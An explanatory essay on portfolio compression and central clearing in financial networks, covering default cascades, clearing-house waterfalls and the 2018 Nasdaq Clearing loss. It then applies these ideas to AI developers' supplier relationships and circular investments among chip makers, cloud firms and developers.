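With default costs, the same network can have more than one solution. Suppose three banks in a circle each have 4 in cash and owe 10 to the next, and the recovery rate is 50%. If all of them pay, each receives 10 and pays 10. But if each receives only 4, it has 8 and defaults, and its creditor receives half of that, or 4. Both outcomes are consistent, so whether the banks fail depends on whether they expect one another to fail.

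Jackson and Pernoud prove that such self-fulfilling defaults are possible if and only if the network contains a certain kind of cycle. They see removing these cycles as the precise benefit of compression. In the example, cancelling the three debts leaves each bank with its 4 in cash and no exposure to the others. A government could also end the freeze by lending one bank 6. That bank would pay its debt, the payments would go round the circle, and the government would get its money back. Jackson and Pernoud show that, in general, the government recovers money that breaks a self-fulfilling cycle, but this does not hold for money that stops an ordinary cascade. Compression prevents the freeze without public money if the banks do it in time.

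Researchers usually compare the best solutions, in which the fewest banks default. Veraart and Zhang also examine the worst ones, because banks can reach them by delaying payment. They apply their model to variation margin, the cash that parties to a derivative send each other as its market value changes. A bank may be solvent and still unable to pay a margin call when it is due. During the 2007–08 crisis, the insurer AIG could not meet margin calls on credit protection it had sold, and the government had to intervene.

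In an earlier model by Bardoscia and colleagues, a bank that is short of cash waits for its own debtors to pay, and then pays either in full or not at all. Veraart and Zhang prove that this leads to the worst solution under zero recovery. This result makes zero recovery more realistic than it may seem, because a creditor who needs money today gets nothing from a bank that is waiting. Even with zero recovery, conservative compression causes no new defaults, though non-conservative compression can.

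The analysis also covers portfolio rebalancing, which adds contracts that offset existing ones. Once each pair of banks has netted its contracts, rebalancing can produce the same exposures as compression. So, as with compression, if no participant defaults, rebalancing does not change the best solution. The guarantee under zero recovery does not hold for every rebalancing run, because a run may increase the net exposure between two banks. But the definitions imply that it holds for netted margin payments if no bank's net exposure to any other increases.

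### Who gains, who loses and who agrees

In the five-bank example, A, B and C would have no reason to reject the run. With full recovery, A and C end with nothing either way, and B gains 2.5. D and E bear the cost but have no vote because they are not participants. *Portfolio Compression* (Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston, 2018) constructs a network with the same problem, in which every participating bank prefers a conservative compression that makes the system as a whole worse off. Providers require unanimous consent from participants, but this does not prevent such compressions.

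*Portfolio Compression in Financial Networks* (Schuldenzucker, 2020) reports that compression may harm the banks that take part as well as the wider system, and gives sufficient conditions under which it benefits everyone. *Portfolio Compression* (Schuldenzucker, 2019) reports that the interests of the banks and the system coincide if compression takes place after the shock, because banks are then obliged to serve their creditors. Regular compression runs, however, take place before anyone knows what the shock will be.

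Another result from Veraart and Zhang concerns the damage that one bank could do to others, and it has a cost for customers. Suppose a bank has outside assets of 100 and claims of 30 on other banks. It owes 60 to other banks and 60 to customers, so its capital is 10. If all its outside assets became worthless, its capital would absorb 10 and its creditors would lose 90. Half of its debts are to banks, so they would lose 45. If the other banks' combined capital was more than 45, they could not all fail by contagion from this bank. Paul Glasserman and Peyton Young proved in 2015 that the same is true of any group of other banks.

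Compression could cancel the bank's 30 of claims against 30 of its debts to other banks. Only a third of its remaining debts would then be to banks, and those banks' maximum loss would fall from 45 to 30. Veraart and Zhang conclude that if the other banks had enough capital to rule out this kind of contagion before compression, they still have enough afterward, provided the compression run does not increase any bank's total debts. But the creditors' total loss would still be 90, so the customers' share would rise from 45 to 60. This shift is an inference from the arithmetic, since the theorem concerns only contagion among the banks.

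Whether compression helps also depends on the size of the shock. In simulations, Schuldenzucker and colleagues found that it could make a system more resilient to small shocks and more vulnerable to large ones. The five-bank network doesn't follow this pattern. Suppose recovery is full and A starts with outside assets of 10, which is just enough to pay everyone. If A loses up to 3, it is the only bank to default with or without compression. If it loses between 3 and 6, compression is harmful because it causes D to default too. If it loses more than 6, four banks default without compression, but only A and D default with it.

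Schuldenzucker notes that the effect of compression can change direction more than once as default costs or outside assets rise. The effect can also depend on how much of a cycle the banks cancel. In an example by Csáji and colleagues, three banks form a cycle of debts and also owe money to two other banks. Cancelling half the cycle lowers the payment to one of these outsiders from about 2.9 to 2.8, but cancelling all of it raises the payment to 3. The other outsider loses in both cases and receives nothing when the whole cycle is cancelled.

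### Choosing which contracts to cancel

Providers could in principle look for the compression that leaves the system safest, instead of the one that removes the most contracts. *Optimal Network Compression* (Amini and Feinstein, 2022) studies that problem. The compression that removes the largest possible amount is easy to compute, but minimising a general measure of risk is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. The proof uses a measure of how widely each bank spreads its debts and covers both conservative and non-conservative compression.

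The two aims lead to the same answer when every bank can pay in full after the largest possible compression, because there are no defaults left to prevent. Under greater stress, the largest compression may be a poor choice. Amini and Feinstein propose testing for this by restoring a small fraction of every debt that the run removed and recalculating the risk. If the risk falls, the run removed too much.

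Amini and Feinstein tested their approach on a network based on data from the European Banking Authority's 2011 stress tests, using a search method that improves candidates by trial and selection. The largest compression was not always the best, and it could even be worse than no compression. The networks they found by directly minimizing risk were considerably safer than the original. However, they built the original network so that conservative compression could cancel every debt between the banks, far more than in the real markets that D'Errico and Roukny measured. They present the case as a counterexample to the idea that the largest compression is always best, and it does not show how often real compression runs do harm.

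The same study casts doubt on a well-known result about network shape. In 2015, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues compared networks of identical banks hit by independent shocks. They found that networks in which every bank dealt with every other were the most stable under small shocks and the least stable under large ones, while the opposite was true of simple rings. Amini and Feinstein found that this pattern did not hold in general for three unequal banks all hit by the same shock. So a regulator would need to know more than the size of a shock to tell whether a dense network was safer.

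Csáji and colleagues show that simpler goals are computationally just as hard. It is NP-hard to decide whether some conservative compression can keep the number of defaults at or below a given limit. The problem remains NP-hard if the provider may only net contracts between pairs of banks, or if defaults destroy no value. Deciding whether compression can save one particular bank is also NP-hard, as is deciding whether it can keep at least three banks solvent.

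Some cases are easier. If banks keep cancelling cycles until none remain, at least one bank will owe nothing and so survive. Csáji and colleagues found an efficient way to decide whether some compression would leave at most one bank in default. They take each bank in turn as the one that fails, and check whether payments could flow through the network so that all the others stay solvent. They do not know whether a similar method exists for two defaults.

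They wrote an optimisation program for practical use that searches for the compression with the fewest defaults. They compared it with no compression and with a simple method that cancels every cycle it finds. The tests used networks of 10 to 500 firms, with ten networks of each size. A defaulting firm could use between 40% and 80% of its outside assets and between 60% and 90% of its incoming payments.

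One set of networks, built from about 1.3 million invoices between Romanian companies, was sparse, typically with about two links per firm. Firms often formed chains from supplier to manufacturer to retailer instead of closed cycles. The simple method prevented at most one default in these networks. The optimisation program prevented many more, partly because it optimised how much of each cycle to cancel and how to combine cycles that shared a debt. The other set consisted of random networks in which each possible debt existed with a probability of 20%, so there were many cycles. Here, defaults were highest without compression, lower with the simple method and lowest with the program. The program sometimes left a cycle intact because the payments going round it kept an important firm solvent.

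These results probably overstate what a provider could achieve. The program was given every firm's outside assets, and so in effect the shock, before it chose what to cancel. The invoice data did not include those assets, so the researchers generated them at random. The program also reached its limit of one hour per simulation on networks of more than 100 firms. The simple method, which is closer to what a provider could do without knowing who will fail, achieved almost nothing on the invoice data.

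### What the models leave out

Most of these models keep the value of outside assets fixed after the initial shock. In a crisis, banks that need cash sell assets, which lowers prices and weakens other banks with the same holdings. Amini and Feinstein leave this effect out for simplicity and acknowledge that it could change which compression is best. Amini and Minca include asset prices and find that compression raises them, which benefits the system overall even though some outsiders may lose. Models with fixed prices may therefore underestimate the benefits of compression.

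Another simplification makes compression look better. The comparisons give each bank the same outside assets whether or not it compresses, so they leave out the losses that follow if a dealer uses the capital freed by compression to trade more or pay its shareholders.

The models also treat contracts as ordinary debts of known size. Credit default swaps on a bank are different, because the amount due depends on whether that bank fails, and one default can create new debts elsewhere in the network. Csáji and colleagues leave such contracts to future work, but they matter in practice because D'Errico and Roukny's data include swaps on financial firms. The models also leave out a benefit of compression, which is that there are fewer contracts to sort out when a dealer fails.

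None of these studies compares losses in an actual default with what they would have been without compression. Such a comparison would require records of the contracts each run removed, the contracts that remained, and the assets of every firm involved.

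## Central clearing: fewer connections through one hub

After compression, the remaining contracts still run directly between firms. Another way to thin out a financial network is to send contracts through a central counterparty (CCP), or clearing house. If Bank A has sold protection to Bank B, the clearing house replaces that contract with two. Bank A sells the protection to the clearing house, which sells the same protection to Bank B. The banks no longer depend on each other to pay, but both depend on the clearing house.

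### A star in place of a web

When every contract in a market goes through one clearing house, the network becomes a star, with the clearing house in the middle and one link to each member. The clearing house can then net all its contracts with a member into a single amount.

In the compression example, the four firms i, j, k and l owed one another 45 in total. After clearing, j owes the clearing house 5 and k owes it 20, while the clearing house owes 15 to i and 10 to l. Each firm's net position is unchanged. Total debt rises from 45 to 50 because every payment passes through the clearing house and so counts twice. But the four firms' claims fall from 45 to 25, all of them on the clearing house.

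Consolidation of AI suppliers would produce much the same shape. If four developers each used the same three evaluators, there would be twelve relationships. If all four moved to a single evaluator, there would be four. Compression does not put anyone in the middle, and its non-conservative form removes intermediaries, so consolidation looks more like central clearing than like compression. This is an inference from the shapes of the networks, and the likeness is incomplete. A clearing house lets its members' opposite debts cancel, and whether supplier relationships contain anything to cancel is a separate question. A clearing house also mostly has to protect itself against a member that cannot pay, whereas developers would mostly worry about the supplier failing them.

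### Who pays when a member defaults

Like Bank A at the start of the airline example, a clearing house has a net position of zero but must still pay what it owes if a member defaults. It must also find someone to take over the defaulter's position, often just after prices have moved sharply against that position.

Clearing houses cover the resulting loss from several sources in a fixed order, known as the default waterfall:

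1. The defaulter's own money comes first. This is the margin it has posted as collateral and its contribution to the default fund, a common fund that all members pay into.
2. The clearing house then uses a set amount of its own capital.
3. If that is not enough, it draws on the other members' contributions to the default fund.

A clearing house has a reason to demand enough margin when its own capital absorbs losses before the other members' money does, but that capital can be small. Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018) explains that EU law required Nasdaq Clearing to put up 25% of its regulatory capital, or 129 million Swedish kronor (SEK). The company had set aside SEK 145 million for all its markets, of which SEK 70 million, about €7 million, was for commodities.

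### The 2018 loss at Nasdaq Clearing

Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, had to use that money in September 2018. Einar Aas, a Norwegian who traded on his own account, had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On Monday 10 September the gap between them widened by €5.56. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the clearing house had set its margin to cover a change of about €4. It demanded more collateral that day. Aas could not pay in full, and the clearing house declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning.

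The clearing house invited four of its members to bid for his portfolio in a closed auction. According to BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), the winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond the collateral Aas had provided. Nasdaq (2018), the parent company, gave the split between its own capital and the members' fund:

| Layer, in order of use | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
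| Aas's margin and fund contribution | Not public | All |
| Clearing house's capital for commodities | €7 million | €7 million |
| Other members' commodity default fund | €166 million | €107 million |
| Further clearing-house capital | SEK 200 million (about €19 million) | None |
| Default fund shared by all its markets | Not stated | None |

The other members therefore bore 94% of the loss that Aas's own money did not cover. Most of the 166 members in the commodities market had no part in his trade. Each had to replace about 68% of its contribution, and all did so by the following Monday. The waterfall worked as designed, and the clearing house stayed open. But everyone who used the hub shared a loss that would otherwise have fallen on Aas's trading partners.

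Nasdaq called the price movement a "Black Swan", 17 times the normal daily change. BIS puts more weight on how the clearing house had set the margin. The clearing house had given Aas a 50% margin discount because it assumed German and Nordic prices would keep moving together. It had also required no extra margin for the size of his position, although he held a large part of a shrinking market that would be hard to sell into.

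Lehman Brothers' default ten years earlier had gone much better. Lehman's interest rate swaps at the London clearing house had a notional amount of $9 trillion, and closing them used only about a third of the margin Lehman had posted. Neither the clearing house nor its members lost anything. According to BIS, the difference was that Lehman's portfolio was fairly balanced and part of a much larger market, so the clearing house could hedge the portfolio and sell it off over several weeks.

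Finansinspektionen, the Swedish regulator, later fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million (about €30 million) for what its *Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300* (2021) describes as serious deficiencies, including an error that had made margins too low on at least one occasion. In a clarification two days later, Finansinspektionen (2021) stressed that it had not established that the error caused the 2018 losses. PostTrade 360 reported that a Stockholm court upheld the fine.

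### When clearing one kind of contract raises exposure

A hub can also increase the amounts that firms stand to lose, because clearing usually covers only some kinds of contract. Suppose Bank A owes Bank B $10 million on credit default swaps and Bank B owes Bank A $10 million on interest rate swaps. Under a netting agreement, the two debts cancel. If only the credit default swaps move to a clearing house, Bank A owes the clearing house $10 million and has a $10 million claim on Bank B with nothing to set against it.

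In 2011 Darrell Duffie and Haoxiang Zhu worked out when the netting gained at the hub outweighs the netting lost between pairs of dealers. In their basic model, N dealers all trade with one another in K classes of contract. The net amount between two dealers in each class is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ for every class. A dealer's exposure to another is the amount the other owes it after netting, or zero if the other owes nothing.

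When a dealer nets m such amounts against each other, its expected exposure is c√m, where c = σ/√(2π). The square root appears because independent amounts partly cancel, so the expected total grows more slowly than their number. One dealer's total expected exposure is then:

- without clearing: c(N − 1)√K
- with one class cleared: c(N − 1)√(K − 1) + c√(N − 1)

With clearing, the dealer still faces N − 1 other dealers, but with one class fewer to net with each of them. The last term is its exposure to the clearing house, where it nets its positions with all N − 1 dealers in the cleared class. Clearing lowers the total only if:

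K < N²/(4(N − 1))

For 12 dealers the limit is 144/44, or about 3.3, so clearing one class helps only if the dealers trade no more than three. In units of c:

| Classes traded by 12 dealers | Expected exposure without clearing | With one class cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 15.6 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 25.3 |

The dealer's exposure to the clearing house is 3.3 regardless of the number of classes. Moving one class to the clearing house reduces the dealer's direct exposure to other dealers by 3.5 when there are three classes, but by only 2.9 when there are four, because a fourth class adds little to exposures that already partly cancel. Clearing one class therefore lowers the dealer's total exposure with three classes and raises it with four. In a large market with N dealers, the limit is close to N/4 classes, so clearing one class reduces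 total exposure only if there are at least roughly four dealers for every class.

### Unequal risks and uneven networks

In practice, classes of derivatives differ greatly in size and risk. Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, used June 2010 market data to estimate how many members a clearing house for credit default swaps would need before it reduced expected exposure. It would need 461 if every class carried the same risk for its size and exposures in different classes were uncorrelated, but only 54 if credit default swaps were three times as risky as the other classes. Adding a 10% correlation between exposures in different classes reduced the number to 17.

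A riskier class makes up more of what dealers owe one another, so moving it to the hub reduces their direct exposures more. Correlated positions, which tend to gain or lose together, offset each other less, so dealers lose less when they stop netting them. Cont and Kokholm based the higher risk on prices between July 2007 and July 2009. That period included the financial crisis, and they used an index of especially volatile borrowers, so a factor of three may be too high for calmer times. Even so, the fall in the threshold from 461 to 17 shows that the original figure is a poor guide to real markets.

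They also simulated a market of 20 dealers, made up of the ten largest in the United States and ten similar European ones. They assumed that the dealers cleared 90% of their interest rate swaps, 85% of their credit default swaps, or both. With normally distributed and uncorrelated exposures, the results were:

| What the dealers clear | Total expected exposure, compared with no clearing |
|---|---|
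| Interest rate swaps only | 74% |
| Credit default swaps only | 102% |
| Each at its own clearing house | 64% |
| Both at one clearing house | 56% |

Clearing only credit default swaps, the smaller market, slightly increased exposure, as Duffie and Zhu had warned. But once the dealers cleared interest rate swaps, adding credit default swaps clearly reduced it, whether or not the same clearing house handled both. The benefit went mainly to the big dealers. State Street, which had few derivatives, gained nothing from any of the four arrangements.

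Cont and Kokholm kept the assumption that every dealer trades with every other. Garratt and Zimmerman (2015), in *Does Central Clearing Reduce Counterparty Risk in Realistic Financial Networks?*, dropped it, because real markets have a few firms with many counterparties and many firms with few. Let S be the number of counterparties of a firm chosen at random. The condition then becomes:

√K + √(K − 1) < (average of S)/(average of √S)

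This is Duffie and Zhu's result if every firm has N − 1 counterparties. Garratt and Zimmerman also tested a "scale-free" network, in which each new firm links to two firms that already trade with each other, so well-connected firms attract more links. When firms in this network traded two or more classes, clearing one of them always raised expected exposure, however large the network grew. Most of its firms have only a few counterparties, so they have little to net at the hub. With two classes, for example, a firm with two counterparties has an expected exposure of 2.8c without clearing and 3.4c with one class cleared.

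Central clearing gave better results in networks with a densely connected core, once they were large enough. When a tenth of the firms were in the core and each of the others had a one-in-ten chance of trading with any given core firm, clearing could lower average exposure only in networks of more than 93 firms.

Clearing may still be worthwhile when it raises average exposure, because it can make exposures less variable. In a sufficiently large scale-free network, clearing raised the average but lowered the variance. A regulator more concerned than dealers about extreme outcomes might therefore require clearing that the dealers would not choose themselves. *Centralized netting in financial networks* (Garratt, 2016) proved that if clearing lowers the average in a network where firms have different numbers of counterparties, it lowers the variance too.

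Garratt and Zimmerman assumed that all classes were equally risky and unrelated, an assumption that Cont and Kokholm had found strongly affects the results. Each of these two studies corrects one weakness in Duffie and Zhu's model and keeps another, and the corrections change the estimated benefit of clearing in opposite directions. All three studies also treat a dollar owed by a clearing house as no safer than one owed by a dealer. If a clearing house is less likely to default, as it usually is, they understate the benefit of clearing.

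### Several clearing houses

If a market uses more than one clearing house, a dealer may owe $10 million to one while another owes the dealer the same amount, and neither clearing house can offset the two debts. D'Errico and Roukny measured how much netting the market loses this way, using the credit default swap data from their study of compression.

They first worked out what a single clearing house can do. Let ε be the market's excess as a share of its total notional amount. If the clearing house nets its contracts with each member, it removes this share of the excess:

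2 − 1/ε

When ε is below one half, the result is negative and clearing increases the total. That happened in the four-firm market, where the excess was 20 out of 45. Excess was mostly much higher in the real markets, so a single clearing house removed a good deal of it, but always less than conservative or hybrid compression did without a hub.

D'Errico and Roukny then took the five largest markets in April 2016 and assigned the positions between each pair of firms at random to one of up to ten clearing houses. They repeated this 1,000 times for each number of clearing houses and averaged the results:

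| Clearing houses | Excess removed if each nets separately | Excess removed with compression across them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66–83% | Not applicable |
| 2 | 54–72% | 63–81% |
| 5 | 36–59% | 64–82% |
| 10 | 15–45% | 65–83% |

The ranges cover the five markets. When ten clearing houses netted separately, most of the benefit was lost, but compression across them restored nearly all of it. Suppose dealer X owes $10 million to one clearing house, which owes $10 million to dealer Y. Y owes the same amount to a second clearing house, which owes it to X. These four debts form a closed cycle, so compression can cancel all of them even though X and Y have no contract with each other.

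The random assignment gives every clearing house a similar share of the market. Real clearing houses differ in size, and D'Errico and Roukny expect the loss to be smaller when a few of them dominate. The results also measure only the volume of contracts, not the losses in a default.

### One hub or several

A single clearing house for all contracts gives the most netting. Garratt shows that merging clearing houses always improves netting, and that a class of contracts new to clearing should go to the largest existing one. A single hub also spares members from monitoring one another and gives supervisors one place to see who holds what. It would also have no rivals to consider when setting margins. Low margins exposed Nasdaq's members, and BIS notes that some observers suggest clearing houses sometimes set margins with their rivals in mind.

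Cont and Kokholm reached the same result on netting but did not recommend a single hub. They warned that a single hub would concentrate systemic risk in one institution and need more sophisticated risk management to handle very different contracts together. They concluded that expected exposure can't determine how many clearing houses there should be, because it leaves out what happens if one of them fails.

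Such failures are rare. BIS's *CCP failures* (2018) counts three in 50 years, in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987. Each followed unusually volatile prices and margin calls that members did not meet. The Hong Kong clearing house stayed shut for four days until the government put in HK$1 billion. Brazil's main derivatives clearing house nearly failed in 1999, after a devaluation caused two members to default. Members can also suffer losses when markets are calm, as in 2013, when a trading error bankrupted a small broker in South Korea and the surviving members of its clearing house had to pay more than $40 million. Three failures are too few to estimate how likely the next one is, especially as clearing houses are now much larger and more tightly regulated. But a clearing house's failure would be a common cause of losses for all its members, including those with no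 connection to the member that brought it down.

Some of the benefits of central clearing may be available without a hub. *TradeMech* (2026) proposes a way to net trades among many firms as fully as possible without shifting anyone's credit risk to a new party, whereas central clearing shifts that risk by design.

Clearing is already concentrated, although the most detailed figures date from 2018. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), from the BIS's quarterly review, reports that clearing houses handled almost two-thirds of over-the-counter interest rate contracts, measured by notional amount. Money and Banking's *Stress testing financial networks* puts the share at about three-quarters, up from less than a quarter a decade earlier. Most of this business went to the London clearing house LCH. According to *Swaps data*, LCH held $137 billion of initial margin for interest rate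 swaps at the end of 2018, and CME, the next largest, held $24.7 billion.

The BIS article points out that clearing houses also deal largely with the same few big banks, so trouble at the banks could worsen trouble at the clearing houses, and vice versa. It argues that supervisors should assess the risks of both together.

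## Whether supplier relationships contain anything to compress

Compression can remove contracts only when they are interchangeable and some offset others, meaning that firms owe one another the same kind of thing in opposite directions. Each firm must also have a net position that compression can leave unchanged, and a single provider must be able to see the contracts. For AI suppliers, offsetting is the most important of these conditions, because without it there is nothing to remove even if the others hold.

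### A network without intermediaries

Suppose three AI developers, X, Y and Z, rent computers from three hosts, P, Q and R. Suppose also that all the computers are identical, which favours the comparison. The table gives the capacity each host must provide to each developer, in megawatts of electricity, a common measure of a data centre's size.

| | Developer X | Developer Y | Developer Z | Total provided |
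|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host P | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Host Q | 0 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Host R | 10 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Total received | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 |

The hosts only provide capacity and the developers only receive it. The hosts' net positions are 60, 40 and 50, and each developer's is −50. The absolute values of all these positions add up to 300. Half of that is 150, which equals the total of all the contracts, so the excess is zero.

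D'Errico and Roukny prove that a network without intermediaries never has any excess to compress. A firm that only provides or only receives has nothing to subtract, so its net position is as large as its gross exposure. Each contract counts towards the gross exposure of both its provider and its receiver, so the gross exposures add up to twice the market's total. Half the sum of the net positions therefore equals that total, which leaves no excess. An intermediary both provides and receives, so its net position is smaller than its gross exposure and the equality no longer holds. D'Errico and Roukny conclude that compression is possible only where there is intermediation. By the same reasoning, they find nothing to compress in exchange-traded markets, which they model as customers who only buy or only sell.

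D'Errico and Roukny do not discuss AI suppliers, so applying their result to these suppliers is an inference, but the inference does not depend on the details of hosting. Evaluators provide tests and data companies provide data, and developers do not provide the same services back. Putting a dollar value on every service and treating them all as one market would still give an excess of zero. Looking at hosting, evaluation and data separately would not uncover any excess either, because D'Errico and Roukny show that a market's excess is at least as large as the excesses of its parts added together.

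Some companies are both developers and hosts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, that Google and SpaceXAI both rent computers to Anthropic. Hosting a competitor does not by itself create excess, because the host is an intermediary only if it also rents the same kind of capacity from somebody else.

Now suppose the developers stop using Host Q. If nobody replaces it, Y receives 20 megawatts instead of 50 and Z receives 40. If Host P takes over Q's contracts, the developers receive as much as before, but P's net position rises from 60 to 100 and Q's falls from 40 to zero. Net positions change in both cases, so neither is compression, which by definition leaves them unchanged. Consolidation under P also leaves gross exposure unchanged at 150.

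The firms could replace the six contracts with four without changing any net position. P would provide 50 megawatts to X and 10 to Y, Q would provide 40 to Y, and R would provide 50 to Z. This would not meet D'Errico and Roukny's definition of compression, which requires at least one firm's gross exposure to fall, because every firm's gross exposure would stay the same or rise. A regulator who counted only relationships might still mistake it for compression. X would also lose all its capacity if P failed, whereas under the original contracts it would keep 10 megawatts from R.

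### Interchangeable services and visible contracts

Of the three services, hosting is the closest to being fungible, because capacity can be measured in units. But Anthropic rents capacity on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and software written for one kind of chip may need a lot of work to run well on another.

Evaluation has no common unit. If one organisation tests whether a model can help with hacking and another tests whether it deceives its users, the developer does not have two units of evaluation. Data has the same problem, since ten thousand answers written by lawyers can't stand in for ten thousand written by doctors. An optimisation program therefore has no net position to hold fixed. It could hold the developer's spending fixed instead, but a developer that moved all its spending from three evaluators to one might not learn the same things about its model.

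Every supply contract contains two opposite obligations, since the host owes computing time and the developer owes money, but cancelling them against each other would end the service. The parties to a swap can net their payments because both pay in money and care only about the difference.

The contracts are also hard for outsiders to examine. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the 2026 filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. It counted 18 relationships, and in only four did both sides' filings name the other party. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai, which its prospectus did not mention. Google's parent, Alphabet, referred to its customer only as "a private company". The contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus are heavily redacted. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO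 exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the missing details include chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding and the capacity targets attached to Amazon's.

Secrecy is probably the easiest of these obstacles to overcome. Developers and suppliers could show their contracts to a provider in confidence, as derivatives dealers do, if they had something to gain.

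### Two meanings of "redundant"

In compression, a contract is redundant when other contracts offset it. Cancelling it removes an exposure to another firm's default and normally leaves everyone as well protected as before. The five-bank example was an exception, but banks do not form circles of debt to spread a defaulter's losses.

A supplier that is redundant in the engineering sense is a backup. Suppose Developer Y needs 50 megawatts, rents all of it from Host P, and pays Host Q to keep another 50 available. Q's capacity normally sits idle, so an accountant looking for savings might well recommend ending the contract. If P's data centre then burned down, Y would have nowhere to run its models.

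An offsetting contract and a backup supplier look similar on an ordinary day because either could be removed without anyone noticing. But when something fails, the contract may pass the failure on to another firm, while the backup can stop it from interrupting the developer's work.

A second supplier is a backup only if it could replace the first. In the table, Host R provides 10 megawatts to Developer X, but it could replace the 40 that X gets from P only if it had 40 to spare. Other suppliers do different jobs and could not replace each other at all. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor measure of how well a developer could cope with losing one. Net positions don't measure this either, since they record what a firm receives now, not what it could obtain in an emergency.

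### Resellers and other middle layers

The comparison with compression is more convincing when a service passes through an intermediary. Suppose Host P rents 20 megawatts to a reseller, which rents the same 20 to Developer X. The contracts total 40 megawatts and the reseller's net position is zero. Contracts for 20 would satisfy everyone's net position, so the excess is 20. Conservative compression can't remove this excess, but non-conservative compression could, by replacing both contracts with one between P and X. X would receive the same capacity, and the reseller's bankruptcy could no longer interrupt it.

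The same reasoning could apply to a data company that passes its orders to a subcontractor. If the company adds nothing, removing it would also mean one fewer organisation handling a developer's confidential material. This is the clearest case of an idea from compression applying to AI suppliers.

Many middle layers add something, however. A reseller might offer technical support, or it might buy from three hosts and move its customers between them when one has trouble, in which case removing it would remove a backup. A shorter chain also doesn't make the developers at the end of it independent of each other. If X and Y rent from different resellers that both use Host P, cutting out the resellers makes the shared dependence easier to see, but a failure at P still stops both developers.

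Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment with money committed by the four financial firms, then lease them to Anthropic. The company buys the equipment outright and rents it out over time, so what it receives differs from what it provides, even though it looks like a dispensable intermediary on a diagram. If Broadcom leased the chips to Anthropic itself, it would have to wait for the rent instead of receiving the sale price. Broadcom still bears some of the risk, because it has promised to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the debt with first claim on the assets.

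### Investment loops between suppliers and developers

Suppliers mostly provide services to developers, but money can circulate between them. Chip makers and cloud companies invest in developers, lend to them or guarantee their debts, and the developers buy chips and computing time from the same companies. The US Federal Reserve discussed this "circular financing" in its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*. 樊 (2026), summarising the report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai in *美联储重磅报告*, writes that such companies could lose far more in a downturn than the debts on their balance sheets suggest.

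Unlike services, the money debts in these loops are fungible, which compression requires. D'Errico and Roukny expect their method to work for non-financial firms wherever there are fungible debts and intermediaries, and say it could reduce total debt and the cash firms need to pay it. How much of these loops consists of such debts depends on the terms of the agreements.

The chip designer Nvidia has repeatedly changed how it supports OpenAI, one of its largest customers. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) traces the relationship to a September 2025 letter of intent, under which Nvidia would commit up to $100 billion to OpenAI's infrastructure. By February 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling that figure "never a commitment". Nvidia bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks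 From $100B to $30B* (2026). In July, it was reportedly guaranteeing $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a data centre. Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026) reported that the guarantee had fallen to less than $120 billion by mid-August.

Suppose Nvidia had agreed to buy the $30 billion of shares but had not yet paid, and OpenAI owed Nvidia $30 billion for chips. The two companies could cancel both payments and exchange the chips for the shares directly. Neither would need to find the cash, but Nvidia would be just as exposed to OpenAI's fortunes, because it would own the same shares. Once Nvidia has paid for its shares, there is no debt left to net, because a shareholder owns part of a company and can't demand a fixed sum back.

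The guarantee leaves even less to cancel. Under an ordinary guarantee of a lease, Nvidia would owe money to the landlord, not to OpenAI, and only if OpenAI failed to pay. If that happened, Nvidia would probably also lose much of the value of its shares in OpenAI, and its chip sales would suffer. Cancelling payments beforehand would not prevent these losses, because they would all come from OpenAI's failure.

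In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure (*Anthropic IPO Preview*). A year later, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft had reached $44.9 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

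If Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to serve Anthropic, money can travel from Nvidia to Anthropic to Microsoft and back to Nvidia. If Nvidia still owed Anthropic its entire $10 billion, Microsoft owed Nvidia $20 billion for chips, and everything was due on the same day, conservative compression could subtract $10 billion from each debt. Nvidia would then owe nothing, Anthropic would owe Microsoft $34.9 billion, and Microsoft would owe Nvidia $10 billion.

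The actual terms don't fit this picture well. Anthropic's commitment to Microsoft runs until May 2033, as Zinner notes, but Microsoft and Nvidia had already paid some of their investment by February 2026, so that part was no longer a debt that anyone could cancel.

Amazon owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing capacity. It also offers Anthropic's Claude models to cloud customers through its Bedrock service, as Fortune (2026) describes, so the two companies owe each other money in the normal course of business. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. When the loans fall due, Amazon may choose to take repayment by "set-off", deducting the loans from what it owes Anthropic under some of their commercial agreements. If Amazon owed $8 billion under those agreements, for example, it could pay $1.8 billion and treat the loans as repaid. This is bilateral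 netting, and it is closer to compression than anything else in these deals.

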